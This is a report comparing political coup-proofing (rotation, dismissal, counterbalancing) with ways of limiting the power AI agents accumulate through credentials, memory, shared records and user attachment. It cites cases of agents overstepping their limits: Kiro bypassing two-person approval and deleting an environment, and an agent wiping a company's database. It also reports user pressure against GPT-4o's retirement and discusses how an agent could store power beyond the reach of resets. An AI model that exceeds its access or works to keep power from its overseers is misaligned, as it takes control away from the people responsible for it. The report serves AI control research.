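# Rotating, resetting and fragmenting AI agents to limit independent power: the evidence from coup-proofing and from AI systems

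## The question and the terms it needs

Coup-proofing is political scientists' term for the measures a ruler takes to make it harder, or less attractive, for the armed forces to seize power. Some rulers move officers from post to post before they can build a following, and some keep rival forces that could fight the regular army if it turned on them. Companies that run AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by themselves, using other software) can take comparable measures. They can move an agent to another job, erase what it has stored, or divide its job among several copies. The question is whether these measures keep an agent from gaining power that nobody meant it to have, and what their drawbacks are.

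A company that makes pumps might let an AI agent run its purchasing for a year. The finance director gives it a payment credential (a credential is any password, key or token that lets its holder use a system). Over the year, the agent opens accounts on suppliers' websites, so it holds passwords the director has never seen. Suppliers' sales staff write to it directly. Its notes record which foundry runs late in August and which one gives a discount for quick payment, and nobody else in the company knows these things. During a shortage in the spring, the director lets it pay deposits above its usual limit and never withdraws that permission. The agent acquires these holdings by doing its job, without bad intentions on anyone's part.

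They could pile up because the purchasing agent has persistent state, which is everything that outlasts one session and shapes later behaviour. By contrast, *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual design as episodic, meaning that an agent receives a task, carries it out and resets, losing whatever it learned. Persistent state covers more than memory in the everyday sense. The survey includes permissions, credentials, lists of open commitments and even a half-completed purchase, and points out that such records can authorise actions as well as inform them. A stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse.

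### Independent power

Independent power is the ability to get things done, or to resist correction, that an agent holds without its principal's continuing consent. The principal is the person or body for whom the agent acts and who may direct and remove it, in this case the company. (AI developers use the word a little more loosely. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, apply it to everyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to, ordinary users included.)

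Capability is different from power. The same model on a computer with no passwords or supplier addresses would negotiate just as well, but it couldn't buy anything.

Authority that the principal has properly granted is different too, because it lasts only as long as the consent does. If the director can stop the payments at any time by cancelling the payment credential, the agent's power to pay is not independent. The deposit permission from the spring, by contrast, is residual authority, meaning permission that still works after the purpose or consent that justified it has ended. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines how eight agents in production use handle authorisation. In tests on three systems, old permissions could be used again after circumstances had changed. Matching each permission more finely to its purpose reduced the exposure but did not remove it, because a user consents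 at one time and the agent acts at another.

Indispensability is the hardest to distinguish from independent power. If the purchasing agent vanished, the company would run short of castings. It would also suffer if it lost the only engineer who understands the boiler, but nobody would say that this alone gives the engineer power over the company. The company can still remove either of them and accept the consequences. Indispensability becomes independent power once the expected consequences stop the principal from making a correction it wants to make. This change is gradual, and it has probably begun when a director puts off changing the agent's instructions until after the busy season.

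Agents may also accumulate resources deliberately, not only as a by-product of their work. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, that an agent needs resources such as money, energy and computing power whatever its goal, and so has a reason to hold on to them. One response is to train agents not to abuse what they hold. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, for example when an authorised person tells it to stop, but they concede that training is far from perfect and could leave a model with harmful values. Measures borrowed from coup-proofing are a hedge against that failure because they limit what an agent holds, however it is inclined to use it.

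### One agent or many

AI agents are harder to count than a ruler's generals. A model's weights are the learned numbers that fix its abilities and dispositions, and they are identical in all its copies. An instance is one running copy with its own context, which consists of its instructions, conversation and notes. Arbel and colleagues describe a hypothetical case set in 2030 in which a home assistant, told to speed up the internet connection, starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because one of the agents had routed traffic through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist. It is not obvious whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

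*This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on how people recognise an AI's character, leaves open whether the boundary of an AI lies at the weights, a single instance, a collective of instances, a lineage, or an instance together with the system around it. For the pump company, the useful unit is the instance with its persistent state, because that is what holds the passwords and what the company can move or wipe. The weights also matter whenever someone proposes having one copy of them check another.

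### Coups and the guardianship dilemma

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military, or by other elites inside the state apparatus, to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet plotters of 1991, who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three, failed. The definition excludes mutinies, such as the revolt of Nepalese police against their officers over bad rations, which never challenged the prime minister. It also excludes foreign invasions, such as the one in which the Tanzanian army drove Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. Powell and Thyne use the same definition in the current version of their data, and have provisionally added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026.

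Coups are relevant to AI agents because a coup requires plotters from the inside, who succeed by turning a ruler's own instruments against him. An AI purchasing agent similarly has passwords and contacts that it acquired while working for the company, although it cannot seize the company.

Rulers cannot simply do without such insiders, yet a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one. This is called the guardianship dilemma. Some governments have resolved it by keeping their armies weak. Powell (2012) notes in *Coups and Conflict* that the United States cut its army to 700 men within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War. The army soon shrank to 80 privates guarding stores at two posts, with no officer above the rank of captain, even though European powers still held land on the country's borders.

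McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, think the dilemma is weaker than most scholars assume, because a general who takes over the state also takes over its enemies. Their model makes this exact. Write *s* for the general's strength (his competence multiplied by his resources), *T* for the size of the outside threat, *b* for what he enjoys under the present ruler on a scale where ruling in person is worth 1, and *c* for the cost of attempting a coup. The ruler's own guard has strength 1. The general beats the guard with probability *s*/(*s* + 1) and the outside threat with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). His two options are then worth:

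- loyalty: *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*)
- a coup: *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*

The coup's payoff includes two fractions because the general must win twice. The article's graphs use *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30. With those values, a general of strength 4 facing a threat of size 1 gets 0.20 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup, so he attempts a coup. If the threat is of size 4, he gets 0.125 from loyalty and 0.10 from a coup, so he stays loyal.

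A ruler who knows *T* can therefore always find a level of resources at which a coup isn't worthwhile, though the army may then be too weak for the enemy. In McMahon and Slantchev's account, this arrangement fails because generals know more about the enemy than rulers do. A ruler who believes the threat is small keeps the army loyal but leaves it unprepared for a large one. If she believes the threat is large, she still withholds some resources for fear of a coup, but gives the army enough to provoke one if the threat is actually small.

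Later work qualifies this account. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) points out that soldiers can also betray a ruler by not defending him against a crowd or a rebel army, and that competent armies have little reason to save him because they often survive a change of regime intact. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine argue that the guardianship dilemma is less severe for rulers who came to power through rebellion, because they can credibly share power with the commanders who fought beside them.

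The point about inherited enemies applies poorly to the pump company, because an agent that kept paying a favoured supplier against orders would not face an invading army afterwards. The director decides how much the agent may spend based largely on the agent's own reports about prices and shortages, so the point about knowledge applies well.

### Coup-proofing

The standard reference for the term is Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, which defines it as the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. Quinlivan found five measures common to the three regimes, and credits the list to Donald Horowitz's 1985 book on ethnic conflict:

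- Family, tribal or religious loyalty decides who gets the posts from which a coup could start.
- A parallel army, reporting to the ruler outside the defence ministry, stands close enough to the capital to fight disloyal units there.
- Several security agencies with overlapping duties watch the army and one another.
- The regime trains regular officers well, since skilled officers see how many units a coup would need and how easily a large plot leaks.
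- Money, from oil in the Saudi and Iraqi cases, pays for all this and buys the loyalty of whole groups.

Rulers have reason to keep more than one security agency. In Iraq in 1973, the head of the Baath Party's security agency, then the regime's only one, came close to overthrowing the regime. Political scientists call the use of parallel forces counterbalancing, and each force kept outside the regular military's command is a counterweight. The Syrian case suggests that counterweights need watching too. The president's brother commanded one with four brigades, and when the president fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that his brother wanted to succeed him. Other special units moved into Damascus to face down the brother's troops, and the stand-off lasted weeks.

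The study is only suggestive evidence that coup-proofing works. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970 by Quinlivan's count, and then none for the rest of the century. But the three regimes are in the study because they survived, and the study does not compare them with regimes that tried the same measures and fell.

The list does not include rotation, although Quinlivan describes Saddam Hussein using party files on tribal ties to move men of doubtful loyalty to the edges of the power structure. Rotation fits more easily into Powell's division between measures that reduce an army's willingness to attempt a coup and measures that reduce its ability to do so. Higher pay reduces willingness, while moving an officer away from the regiment that would follow him reduces ability. The measures open to the pump company also reduce ability.

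### Rotation, reset and fragmentation

This report examines rotating, resetting and fragmenting AI agents. Companies have three other measures that closely resemble these. The table shows what each measure would mean for the purchasing agent.

| Measure | Applied to the purchasing agent | What it leaves in place | Nearest human practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rotation**: moving an agent to another post while keeping it in service | The agent goes to travel bookings and another takes over purchasing | Its notes, and any password nobody has changed | Reshuffling officials or officers |
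| **Reset**: returning an instance to an earlier or blank state | The company wipes its notes and history, and it carries on purchasing | The weights, and everything stored outside the instance | None that is close |
| **Fragmentation**: splitting work, information or permissions among separate instances so that none holds enough to act alone | One instance chooses suppliers, another approves orders, a third pays | The combined power of all the instances | Counterbalancing, and the office rule that whoever approves a bill may not pay it |
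| **Dismissal**: removing an agent from service altogether | The company takes the agent off all work but keeps its files | The saved state, from which the agent could return | Sacking an official, or a purge when many go at once |
| **Revocation**: withdrawing one permission | The company cancels the payment credential | The post, the notes and the contacts | Taking away a manager's right to sign cheques |
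| **Permanent shutdown**: ending an instance for good | The company stops the agent and deletes its saved state | The weights, and orders already placed | None that is close |

Dismissal can be reversed, for people as well as for software. During its war with Iran, Iraq reinstated junior officers it had purged earlier.

Of the three measures, rotation is the most similar to its human model. A governor who moves to another province keeps his memories and leaves his friends behind, but a company that moves an AI agent can send its notes along, leave them for the successor or destroy them. That choice can make rotation more or less effective. Fragmentation has a similar purpose to counterbalancing, but Saddam Hussein could fill his Republican Guard with men from his home town, whose loyalties differed from those of the regular army. AI instances that share weights also share dispositions, so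 whatever would lead one to misuse a payment might lead another to approve it.

Of the three measures, only resetting has no direct equivalent in coup-proofing. A ruler cannot erase a general's memory of his fellow officers and still have him command a division. The closest substitute is to replace him with an equally talented newcomer, but the old general remains free and keeps everything he knows. Among AI agents, by contrast, resetting after each task is the older practice, and developers later added persistence because it was useful.

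### What would count as working

The question for any of these measures is whether it limits accumulation, which depends on the carry-over share, the fraction of an agent's accumulated power that survives a reset or a rotation. Suppose the purchasing agent gains one unit of independent power a month and the company resets it every month. If nothing survives, the agent never holds more than one unit. If half survives each reset, its power climbs towards two units, and if nine-tenths survives, it climbs towards ten. At that point the resets interrupt the work but do little to limit the agent's power. In general, the ceiling is one month's gain divided by one minus the carry-over share. Real accumulation is surely less regular than this, but a frequent and seemingly thorough measure can still fail because most of the power sits somewhere it does not reach.

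The other question is how much the measure harms performance. The usual standard for armies is military effectiveness, or how well a force turns its soldiers and equipment into results in battle. For the pump company, the harm would be late castings, missed discounts, and the weeks a successor needs to learn which foundry to avoid in August.

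## What a long-running AI agent accumulates, and where it is kept

Whether moving or wiping an agent reduces its power depends on where that power is kept. The pump company can delete some of its purchasing agent's holdings in a second, because they are files on its own computers. Others are on suppliers' websites, or in the habits of sales staff who are used to writing to the agent. The table lists seven places where power can be kept, and its last column shows whether a holding goes with the instance, with the model (so that every copy has it) or with the post (so that the next agent in the job gets it).

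| Store | Who can see it | Who can erase it | What it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or anyone if the developer has published them | The developer, unless it has published them | The model |
| Current context | The company, while the session lasts or if it keeps logs | The company, by ending the session | The instance |
| Memory files | The company and the agent | Either of them, though copies may remain | The instance, unless the company passes them on |
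| Credentials and permissions | The issuer, and the company if it keeps a list | The issuer | The post, or a person who lent them |
| Records shared with other agents | Every agent and person with access | Whoever runs the shared store, but not the copies readers have made | No single instance |
| Money and computing accounts | The account holder and the bank or cloud provider | The account holder | The post |
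| Habits and attachments of people | Nobody completely | Nobody directly | The instance, the model or the post, depending on what people are attached to |

### The seven stores

A year of purchasing work doesn't change an agent's weights unless somebody trains the model further. A company that rents its model from a developer can't inspect or delete the weights. If the developer has published them, nobody, including the developer, can withdraw them.

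In the laboratory study *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents in February 2026 on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to files, email and chat. Each agent had 20 gigabytes of storage, which held a long-term memory file, daily logs, and files describing its personality and operating instructions. The agents could edit all of these, including the instructions. Context normally vanishes, but before OpenClaw compresses a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save the important parts to memory.

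Owners do not always control what gets erased. A researcher told a secret to one of these agents, which someone else owned, and then pressed it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email account. It lost access to its mail and did not properly check that the secret was gone. Removing an entry from an agent's main store may also leave its content in the summaries and search indexes that the software built from it, as Ding and colleagues point out.

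Credentials are harder to keep track of, because a credential may grant more access than its holder realises. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reported incidents, describes a coding agent that used an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed the agent to delete live data, and it erased the database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds.

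Shared records can outlast every instance that wrote them. Ding and colleagues give the example of MetaGPT, a framework for teams of agents that post to a common message pool with no way to delete or revoke an entry. They also cite experiments in which a bias stored in shared records passed to agents that joined later.

Money usually belongs to the post, since the account is in the company's name. But an agent that can reach a stored payment card can still spend when nobody asked it to. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Arbel and colleagues propose going further and giving AI agents money of their own. Their "algorithmic corporation" would have human owners but AI managers, and it could hold property and make contracts in its own name. A digital certificate would mark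 its official acts, and the manager could give other agents limited permissions. This is meant to clarify whom the law should hold responsible, but the money would no longer belong to a post that the pump company controls.

Some of what an agent accumulates is kept in people's habits, which a company can control less than any other store. If a foundry's sales staff write to a general purchasing address, their goodwill passes to whichever agent answers it next, but if they trust a particular agent's memory of past dealings, their goodwill is tied to that instance. Some people become attached to the model itself, as users of GPT-4o did.

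### Six questions about each holding

The table describes whole stores, but a single file can contain both a harmless fact and a permission to spend. Ding and colleagues put six questions to each item of persistent state. Here they are, applied to the permission to pay higher deposits that the finance director gave the purchasing agent in the spring:

- **Authority:** who or what allows this item to influence an action? The finance director did, during the shortage.
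- **Scope:** which users, tasks, tools and period does it cover? The director meant deposits on castings until the shortage ended, but may never have written down an end date.
- **Mutability:** can anyone revise it, replace it or let it expire? The director can, after remembering that it exists.
- **Provenance:** where did it come from, and what has changed it since? The agent's notes may have boiled the director's message down to "higher deposits OK".
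- **Recoverability:** can the company trace and undo what followed from it? It can find the payments, but may not get the money back.
- **Actionability:** is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? This item licenses payments, so a mistake about it costs more than a mistake about a foundry's opening hours.

The answers depend on one another. Without provenance, for example, the company can't establish who granted the authority.

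Researchers have studied how agents store and retrieve material far more than how anyone takes it away from them. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored material and 200 with writing it. Only 72 deal with authority, the fewest for any of the survey's six questions. Only 27 offer a way to roll back decisions based on a bad record, and none of them reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires.

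These figures count published works, so they do not show that five-sixths of the agents in use lack controls on authority. A company may expire its keys with ordinary security software that no paper on AI memory mentions. The imbalance in the research is probably real, though, because even when Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on authority, deletion and rollback, the share of works on governing state rose only from about a sixth to about a third. The share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback has also grown, from 12 per cent of those published in 2023 to 46 per cent in 2026.

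Credentials fit the same pattern. The survey found mechanisms for granting and checking permission, but almost none for withdrawing it as circumstances change or for establishing afterwards whether an agent's authority was still current when it acted. Most of the works treat a credential as something an engineer configures when installing the agent. Ding and colleagues found almost nothing on retiring a token once its purpose has lapsed, or on recording which credential allowed which action. Tokens that are not retired leave the agent with residual authority, which *When Consent Outlives Context* found in working systems.

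Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's stored state needs controls once it includes things that have consequences. They consider the objection that most of what an agent stores is disposable, and that an assistant serving one trusted user hardly needs elaborate permissions, but they accept it only where the state is short-lived. The purchasing agent's notes on late deliveries could go uncontrolled without much harm, but its authority to pay deposits would need controls.

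### Authority that spreads, and people who stop checking

Wang and colleagues looked for such failures in 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures, which they sorted into twelve kinds. They also separated incidents at low autonomy, where a person takes part at each step, from those at high autonomy, where the agent works by itself between check-ins. In 44 incidents, 16 at low autonomy and 28 at high, permission given for one purpose extended to other activities.

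The best-documented example is from Amazon, where Kiro, the company's coding agent, inherited an engineer's elevated access in December 2025 when it was assigned to fix a bug. The access also gave Kiro the engineer's place in the approval process, which let it bypass the rule that two people normally had to approve changes to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours.

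The failure seen in these 44 cases appears in about 12 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents and under 4 per cent of the low-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues draw no inference from such differences, because the databases contain only failures that became public. The count is also incomplete for those databases. The researchers checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all. One incident can also count under several of the twelve kinds, so the totals can't be added together.

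More importantly, the category shows that permissions outlive or outgrow their purpose in commercial products without anyone intending it, but not that 44 agents gathered power. In Kiro's case, the authority moved in a single step. Wang and colleagues describe two other cases from the category in detail. In one, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning material from code repositories after their owners had made them private. The other is an allegation that Apple's assistant Siri recorded conversations not meant for it, which Apple settled without admitting liability.

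Another of the twelve kinds is drift in an agent's behaviour over repeated use, which accounts for 56 incidents. Such drift can leave an agent with less power. For example, Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers talked it into giving away goods and setting prices to zero until the business went broke.

Growing reliance on agents accounts for 54 incidents, 49 of them at low autonomy. Most involve emotional dependence on chatbots, which can develop through repeated conversation alone. The high-autonomy cases are closer to the pump company's situation. In one, a Tesla driver had used Autopilot for months before a fatal trip on which he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes. A director who has approved a year of sensible orders may likewise stop reading new ones, which would give the agent more freedom even though its permissions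 are the same.

### GPT-4o and power through relationships

GPT-4o had no bank account and no elevated access, so it is a useful test of whether relationships alone can protect an AI system from its developer. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024, and it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours and brought the model back as an option for paying customers.

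The reprieve lasted about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that it did. Other companies' software could still use the model, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on January 14, 2027.

Many of the protesters were attached to the model, although each had talked to a great many instances of it, since every new conversation starts another. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a user whose companion had a name: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." ChatGPT was still there, but for this user Rui was not. A larger study points the same way. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August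 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers. Only 11 per cent cited personal support or a shared history of working together, which is the reason closest to attachment to a particular instance and its memories. The categories overlap, however, and most posts that mentioned this history also mentioned trust or the relationship. (Wu had a language model sort the posts, and chose GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute.)

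Users protested for reasons besides attachment. Lai examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written in the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment and 13 per cent expressed dependence on the model for work. Some expressed both, and roughly two-thirds expressed neither. Some users objected chiefly to losing the choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights.

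GPT-4o fits the definition of independent power, because OpenAI wanted to withdraw it and for six months did not. But customers exercised that power on the model's behalf, and OpenAI may have restored it simply because they wanted it. The withdrawal was also partly a correction. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance than with GPT-4o among GPT-5's improvements, so the people who relied most on the old model had the strongest reason to fight the change. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

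OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o, after responding to complaints by giving GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and more adjustable warmth. It reported that by January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage may understate users' attachment, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. The campaign to save the model continued after its retirement. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), published in October by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported a campaigner's proposal that OpenAI publish the weights as an archive. If OpenAI agreed, users' attachment would have made the model permanently available, because the company could not withdraw the weights once they were published.

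The case suggests that moving or resetting one instance would do little to reduce this kind of power at the pump company. Sales staff who like how the model writes would find that the next instance writes the same way. Changing the model would remove what they are attached to, but a model change is also what set off the protest.

### Drift and deliberate accumulation

GPT-4o gained its defenders through ordinary use, and nothing suggests that it set out to recruit them. Most of the purchasing agent's holdings came about the same way. This kind of accumulation happens through drift or convenience, when a person grants access to save time or an agent stores something for a task, and nobody clears up afterwards. Accumulation is deliberate when the agent acquires or keeps something because it will be useful beyond the task. The two can look identical in a log. A new supplier account may be necessary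 for this week's order or an attempt to secure access for next year. Removing the account and watching whether the agent tries to get it back would be more informative, since an agent that had no further use for it should not try.

There is plenty of evidence for drift, though little of it measures how common drift is. Besides the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, Ding and colleagues describe research on how routine interactions can weaken an agent's habit of asking for confirmation. For example, if a user shows a preference for fast checkout over many conversations, the agent can come to treat it as permission to buy without asking. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that the same process happens in whole organisations, where people give control away "one delegation at a time", but they did not measure how fast it happens.

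The case for deliberate accumulation rests more on theory. Arbel and colleagues argue that any goal requires resources. They add that if AI-run corporations competed, those that squandered their money and computing power would die out, leaving the ones that held on to resources, whether or not any agent had set out to hoard them. This selection argument can't be tested because no such corporations exist.

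Observations of AI agents give mixed evidence on whether they accumulate things deliberately. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents two ways to act unprompted: a check-in every 30 minutes and a scheduler for future tasks. An agent that wanted to build something up could have written itself a to-do list and worked through it. The agents rarely used either, and tended to ask for detailed instructions even after being told to act on their own. This is only mild evidence against deliberate accumulation, because the study lasted two weeks and used models from early 2026. But Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that when OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had built during internal evaluations, the agents built a new one within days of restarting.

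The difference matters for any measure that works by repeated removal. With drift, the carry-over share stays roughly at the level set by the company's own procedures. An agent trying to keep its power could put more of it where the reset does not reach, such as in shared records or accounts on suppliers' websites. This would raise both the carry-over share and the ceiling on the agent's power, even though the company was still resetting the agent every month.

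## Rotating officials and officers: what the evidence shows

Much like the purchasing agent, an official who stays in one post for years appoints people who owe him their jobs, gets outsiders used to dealing with him, and learns things about his department that nobody above him knows. Moving him to another ministry takes away most of these advantages. His appointees stay behind and answer to somebody else, and his knowledge of customs duties, for example, is of little use in the ministry of health.

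Rotating officials has a drawback for rulers, who also benefited from the officials' knowledge. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) quotes the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that a dictator may move officials out of jobs that suit them "simply because it is safer for him".

Sacking the official would also remove him from his post, but it would end his stake in the regime. In Gabon, the president dismissed Raymond Ndong Sima as prime minister in 2014 and offered him no significant post. Ndong Sima left the ruling party and ran against the president in 2016 and again in 2023. The prime ministers before and after him went on to senior positions, and neither defected. Baturo and Olar argue that ministers who watch a ruler sack their peers year after year expect to be sacked too, so they have less to lose by plotting. They argue that ministers expect to stay when the ruler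 finds new jobs for the people he moves.

### Reshuffles, dismissals and the survival of autocrats

Baturo and Olar tested this reasoning on 402 autocrats in 109 countries between 1967 and 2020. Their data cover 25,745 officials and record who held which cabinet post in July of each year. For each cabinet they calculated two yearly rates:

- **Reshuffle rate:** the share of members who hold a different post from the year before, or who have returned after a spell outside the cabinet.
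- **Dismissal rate:** the share who have left the cabinet for good.

The average autocrat reshuffled 18 per cent of the cabinet in a year and dismissed 22 per cent. Baturo and Olar estimated how each rate related to the ruler's chance of losing office the following year. They adjusted for factors including the ruler's age, the country's wealth and population, the type of regime, protests and failed coups. They ran similar tests on coup attempts and income per head.

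| Outcome | As reshuffles rise | As dismissals rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler's yearly risk of losing office | Falls from about 12 to 4 per cent | Rises from about 6.5 to 23.5 per cent |
| Likelihood of a coup attempt | No significant change | Rises by about 4.5 percentage points |
| Income per head | No significant change | Falls by 7 to 8 per cent |

These are the largest differences the estimates allow, because they compare a ruler who keeps every minister in the same post with one who moves or dismisses the whole cabinet. Differences between rulers are usually smaller. If the estimates reflect cause and effect, a ruler with a 10 per cent risk of losing office would cut it to just under 8 per cent by reshuffling an extra fifth of the cabinet, but raise it to about 13 per cent by dismissing an extra fifth.

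The simple averages are stronger evidence against dismissals than for reshuffles. Rulers who lasted more than ten years in power dismissed 18 per cent of the cabinet in a typical year, while other rulers dismissed 32 per cent. The two groups reshuffled nearly the same share, 20 and 18 per cent respectively.

### Whether the rates explain survival

These rulers chose their own personnel policies, and a ruler may keep rivals in the government because he is already secure. Baturo and Olar looked for signs of this. Rulers who had founded their state or taken power in a coup did not reshuffle or dismiss officials at significantly different rates from other rulers, and the pattern held when Baturo and Olar compared each country only with itself in other years. They also found that neither rate predicted a ruler's death from natural causes. A link would have pointed to some hidden difference between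 rulers, but this test is weaker than it looks because a hidden advantage such as political skill need not affect when a ruler dies.

Regime type is another possible explanation. *Dominant party rule, elections and cabinet instability in African autocracies* finds that leaders of dominant parties dismiss fewer ministers than personalist leaders, who rule without a strong party. A low dismissal rate might therefore reflect a strong party, and the party, rather than the low dismissal rate, might protect the ruler. Baturo and Olar's adjustment for regime type partly addresses this, but it cannot capture how strong each party was.

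Baturo and Olar count a departure as a dismissal only if the minister never returns. A ruler who fell in his second year had little time to bring anyone back, so some of his temporary removals may count as dismissals only because he fell. The main results held when Baturo and Olar counted every departure as a dismissal, even if the minister later returned. The categories are still rough. Ministers who died, retired or became ambassadors count as dismissed. Nguza Karl-i-Bond, the foreign minister of Zaire, counts as reshuffled, although the regime arrested him and sentenced him to death in 1977 before giving him the same job in 1979.

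The finding on coup attempts matters more for the question of independent power. If rotation protects rulers by stopping officials from building a following, coup attempts ought to become rarer as reshuffles increase, but Baturo and Olar found no significant change. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large fall in attempts or a sizeable rise. Reshuffles might make attempts fail more often without making them less frequent, or protect rulers from losing office in other ways. They did not test how reshuffles work. They regard part of the effect as psychological, and measuring the rest would require data on each minister's budget, appointees and influence. They measured how long rulers lasted, but not how much power ministers lost when they changed posts.

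Communist politburos, the committees that ruled in place of a cabinet, provide separate evidence on dismissals. Over a combined 442 years of rule between 1917 and 1991, going from the lowest to the highest dismissal rate raised the leader's risk of losing office by 40 percentage points. Members' deaths in office had no significant effect, which suggests that turnover alone did not raise the risk. The politburos provide almost no evidence on reshuffles, because Baturo and Olar could identify only 25 members who had moved to a post of similar standing.

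### Rulers who kept their officials moving

Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965, is the standard example of a ruler who relied on rotation. He began with bloody purges, then switched to moving officials between posts. In January 1967 he appointed eight commissioners to run the regions. He replaced five of them in August, and after that he moved commissioners at least once a year. During his rule he reshuffled the cabinet about 60 times. Former ministers received profitable business opportunities and knew they could return to government however corrupt or inefficient they had been. Mobutu's officials therefore had little chance to build a regional following and good reason to wait for their next job. The arrangement lasted until 1997, when a rebel army drove him out.

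In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko has similarly rotated the people best placed to overthrow him. Eight men headed the security police, still called the KGB, between 1994 and 2020. Two went on to run the Security Council, one became defence minister, two became ambassadors, two took over large state companies and one retired. When mass protests followed the rigged election of 2020, Lukashenko moved the officials who had failed to prevent them into other jobs. The only prominent defector was a former minister of culture. Baturo and Olar attribute this loyalty to years of reshuffles, but officials may also have stayed loyal out of fear or because they doubted the protesters would win.

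Their Russian data show the same preference. Vladimir Putin had between 150 and 170 leading officials in any year. On average, twelve changed posts each year and seven left, mostly to retire. Sergey Naryshkin moved six times, between the presidential administration, the cabinet, parliament and the foreign intelligence service. Senior officials continued to obey Putin during the mutiny of June 2023. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran a private army and had no government post from which Putin could have moved him.

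Rotating senior officials also leaves the lower ranks in place. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia regularly moved his officials between posts and survived a coup attempt in 1960, but junior officers and soldiers deposed him in 1974. A ruler who has just survived a coup attempt often can't tell who supported it. Woldense argues in *What Happens When Coups Fail?* (2022) that rulers then deliberately bring other officials into the centre of the regime. Appointments would then be a way to weaken opponents the ruler can't identify. Baturo and Olar's results fit this. After a failed coup, reshuffles went with an especially large fall in rulers' risk, and dismissals no longer raised the risk as they did at other times.

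### Dismissing officers who have troops

A commander who fears dismissal already has soldiers he can use to resist it, whereas a minister would first have to find some. On July 24, 2023, President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger decided at a cabinet meeting to dismiss the head of his presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani, and two days later Tchiani overthrew him.

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) describes a similar case. In 1999 Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours the army had arrested both him and Sharif. Musharraf's carry-over share, in the terms used for the purchasing agent, was high because he had lost his post but kept the loyalty of other officers, which he needed for a coup.

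Such cases are memorable because the purges failed. Sudduth examined 438 rulers in 111 countries between 1969 and 2003 and found political purges of officers in 320 of 3,200 years of rule, so what needs explaining is how rulers so often get away with them. Sudduth's answer is a model with two periods. Write *p₁* for the officers' chance of a successful coup now and *p₂* for their chance later if the ruler does nothing. A purge of size *c* leaves *p₁* alone, because dismissed officers keep their influence for a while, but reduces the later chance to *p₂*/(1 + *c*). The officers put up with the purge as long as waiting is at least as good as striking now:

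*p₂*/(1 + *c*) ≥ *p₁*

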